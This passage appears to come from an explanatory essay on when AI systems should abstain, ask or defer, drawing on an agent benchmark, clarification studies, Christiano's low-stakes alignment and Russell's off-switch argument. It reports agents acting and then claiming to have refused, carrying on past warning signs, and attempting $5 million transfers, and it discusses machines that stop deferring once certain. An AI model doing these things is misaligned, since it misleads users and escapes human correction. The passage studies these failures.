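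Their algorithm treats each threshold as a slot machine in a bandit problem, but learns about many machines at once. If the system answers with a confidence of 0.8 and gets a thumbs-down, every threshold up to 0.8 would have led to the same bad answer, so the algorithm can lower its estimates for all of them. If the system abstains at that confidence, it would also have abstained under any other threshold above 0.8. With 1,000 thresholds, this lowers the bound on regret by a factor of about 32.

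Over T rounds, the number of errors then exceeds α times the number of answers by at most order √T. With α at 5% and a million answers, that allows 50,000 errors plus about 1,000 more, ignoring constants. This is a good guarantee for trivia, and it doesn't assume that future questions resemble past ones. But it counts a wrong date and a wrong drug dose equally, and it relies on users noticing errors, when someone who has just paid a fraudster may well rate the answer positively.

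### Agents that act

An agent's mistakes can do more harm than a wrong answer, so by Chow's rule it should ask more readily. Liu and colleagues tested this with 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail, so that the agent should go ahead with one and refuse or ask about the other. For example, a file's label might give its version as 2024 while the official register gives 2025. An agent gets credit only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

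The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%. On average, models were right on 80.6% of the tasks where they should have acted and 59.1% of those where they should have held back. Higher stakes made no clear difference to how often agents declined. They declined 63% of the time when a task would change something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and 62% of the time when it only required a report.

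In 17.8% of the runs that called for abstention, the agent took no harmful action but didn't explain that anything was wrong, so the user had nothing to respond to. In 2.6%, it acted and then told the user that it had refused. Where the warning sign came up only during the task, the agent had already received it in 74% of the failures and carried on, so missing information wasn't the main problem.

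There is some reason to expect better from models released since. Later models in the Claude and Gemini families were clearly better at abstaining, but those in the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families got better at acting and worse at abstaining. Whether agents learn restraint seems to depend on what developers train for, and it doesn't come automatically with skill.

### Too few questions, then too many

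A model can ask what the user meant instead of refusing. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that language models can usually tell whether a question is ambiguous when asked, but rarely ask for clarification when they have to answer it. Giving them retrieved documents makes them ask even less often, whether or not the question is ambiguous.

Making models ask more often is not enough. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) compares several strategies on ambiguous questions, using a program to simulate the user.

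| Strategy | Final accuracy | Wrong assumptions | Repeated or irrelevant questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special strategy | 63.5% | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| Ask for clarification | 59.8% | 0.28 | 2.74 |
| DisPO, guided by signs of user dissatisfaction | 64.7% | 0.68 | 0.26 |

The clarifying strategy avoids about half a wrong assumption per conversation but asks 2.6 more useless questions, or about five for each wrong assumption avoided. Accuracy also falls. DisPO avoids fewer wrong assumptions but asks hardly any useless questions, and its accuracy is slightly higher than with no strategy. For the hotel assistant, where a question costs $1 and a mistake costs $10, five useless questions would cost $5, which is worth spending to avoid a $10 mistake but would not be if a mistake cost $3.

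Real people, unlike simulated users, might get bored and start approving requests without reading them. The probability r of a bad answer would then rise with the number of questions, so a trivial question would not only take two minutes but also make the next answer less reliable. Suppose, to use invented figures, that one request in 100 is dangerous. If the assistant asks about all 100 and the person reads only half of them, they catch the dangerous one half the time. If it asks only about the ten that look riskiest and the person reads them all, they catch the dangerous one whenever it is among the ten, say 90% of the time. The right number of questions depends on how fast a real person's attention fades, which experiments with simulated users can't measure.

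### Does competence require failure?

If a machine can only become competent by failing, asking questions can at best delay its mistakes. *Superintelligent AI will make mistakes*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, defends a version of the view that competence requires failure. It distinguishes knowing *that* something is so from knowing *how* to do it, and argues that people get theoretical knowledge mostly by trying things and recording what happens. Books can pass on the results of past failures, but the post argues that a superintelligent machine attempting something radically new will have no book to learn from and will have to fail first. It warns that a machine experimenting with advanced physics could kill people by accident, and that people might not recognise the error in time to stop it.

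Readers of the post objected that existing records may hold far more practical knowledge than anyone has extracted. One argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine could fit a simulation to its data and practise in it. A simulation built from millions of identical parts has few independent numbers to estimate, so it may need little data. The same reader conceded that this approach fails in one case, because a machine can't simulate a machine smarter than itself without in effect building it.

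There is a stronger objection when it comes to learning values. An assistant that chooses its own questions can find a cut-off among 1,024 possibilities from ten answers, without making a mistake, because failure is only one way to get information. This works because somebody already knows the answer. Nobody knows how an untried reactor will behave, so the post's argument is much stronger for engineering than for values. It may still apply to some values. A person who has never lived alone may not know whether they would like it, and they can't find out by answering questions.

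### Mistakes small enough to accept

Even if some failures are unavoidable, they might not matter. In *Low-stakes alignment*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions and only care about the average over a long period. In such a situation, if a system behaves badly when conditions change, its developers can collect new data and retrain it before anything irreversible happens.

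Let ρ be the most that a single decision can change the outcome, k the number of decisions before retraining takes effect, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is then to lose no more than order

ρk√T

compared with a system that has the right aims. If a decision can cost at most $10, retraining takes 100 decisions and there are a million decisions in all, the limit is about $1 million out of a possible $10 million. With 100 times as many decisions, the share falls from 10% to 1%. But if a single decision could lose $1 million, the same formula gives $100 billion, and the guarantee means nothing.

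Christiano offers this as a simpler problem to solve first and doesn't claim that it describes the world. One difficulty is that many copies of a system may err together. If a million copies each make ten decisions a day and developers retrain them weekly, k is 70 million, and mistakes costing $10 each could add up to $700 million before the first correction.

Christiano himself raises the more serious objection, which is that things could get worse in thousands of small steps, each harmless on its own and none of which people understand. Small stakes give people time to notice a mistake, but that doesn't help if they can't recognise it. Retraining corrects only the errors that show up in the feedback, and the argument for the bound assumes that developers can compute exactly how good each decision was.

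### Should an uncertain machine defer?

Stuart Russell, who worked with Plaut on asking for help, argues that machines should be uncertain about what people want and should therefore let people correct them or switch them off. Suppose a machine estimates that its plan has a 60% chance of being worth $100 to a person and a 40% chance of costing them $100. Acting is worth $20 on average, and doing nothing is worth $0. Letting the person decide is worth $60 on average if they block the plan exactly when it is bad.

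Deferring gains $40 over acting: the 40% chance of harm multiplied by the $100 it would cost. So this is Chow's rule with the off switch in place of the question, and it has the same weaknesses. If the person decides wrongly more than 40% of the time, the machine does better by ignoring them. The machine also gains less from deferring as it becomes more certain. When the chance of harm is 0.001%, the gain is a tenth of a cent, and even a small inconvenience outweighs it.

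This is a problem because a machine can become certain without knowledge. The payment assistant became certain after two questions and was wrong about every stranger. A machine like that stops deferring just when the person most needs to overrule it. Designers can keep the machine uncertain, for example by making it give weight to very pessimistic hypotheses, but then it also asks about many harmless things.

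It is safer to add limits that don't depend on the machine's estimate of its own uncertainty, such as a spending cap. Three of the agents in Liu and colleagues' tests tried to transfer $5 million when they should have held back. The transfers failed only because the simulated account didn't have enough money.
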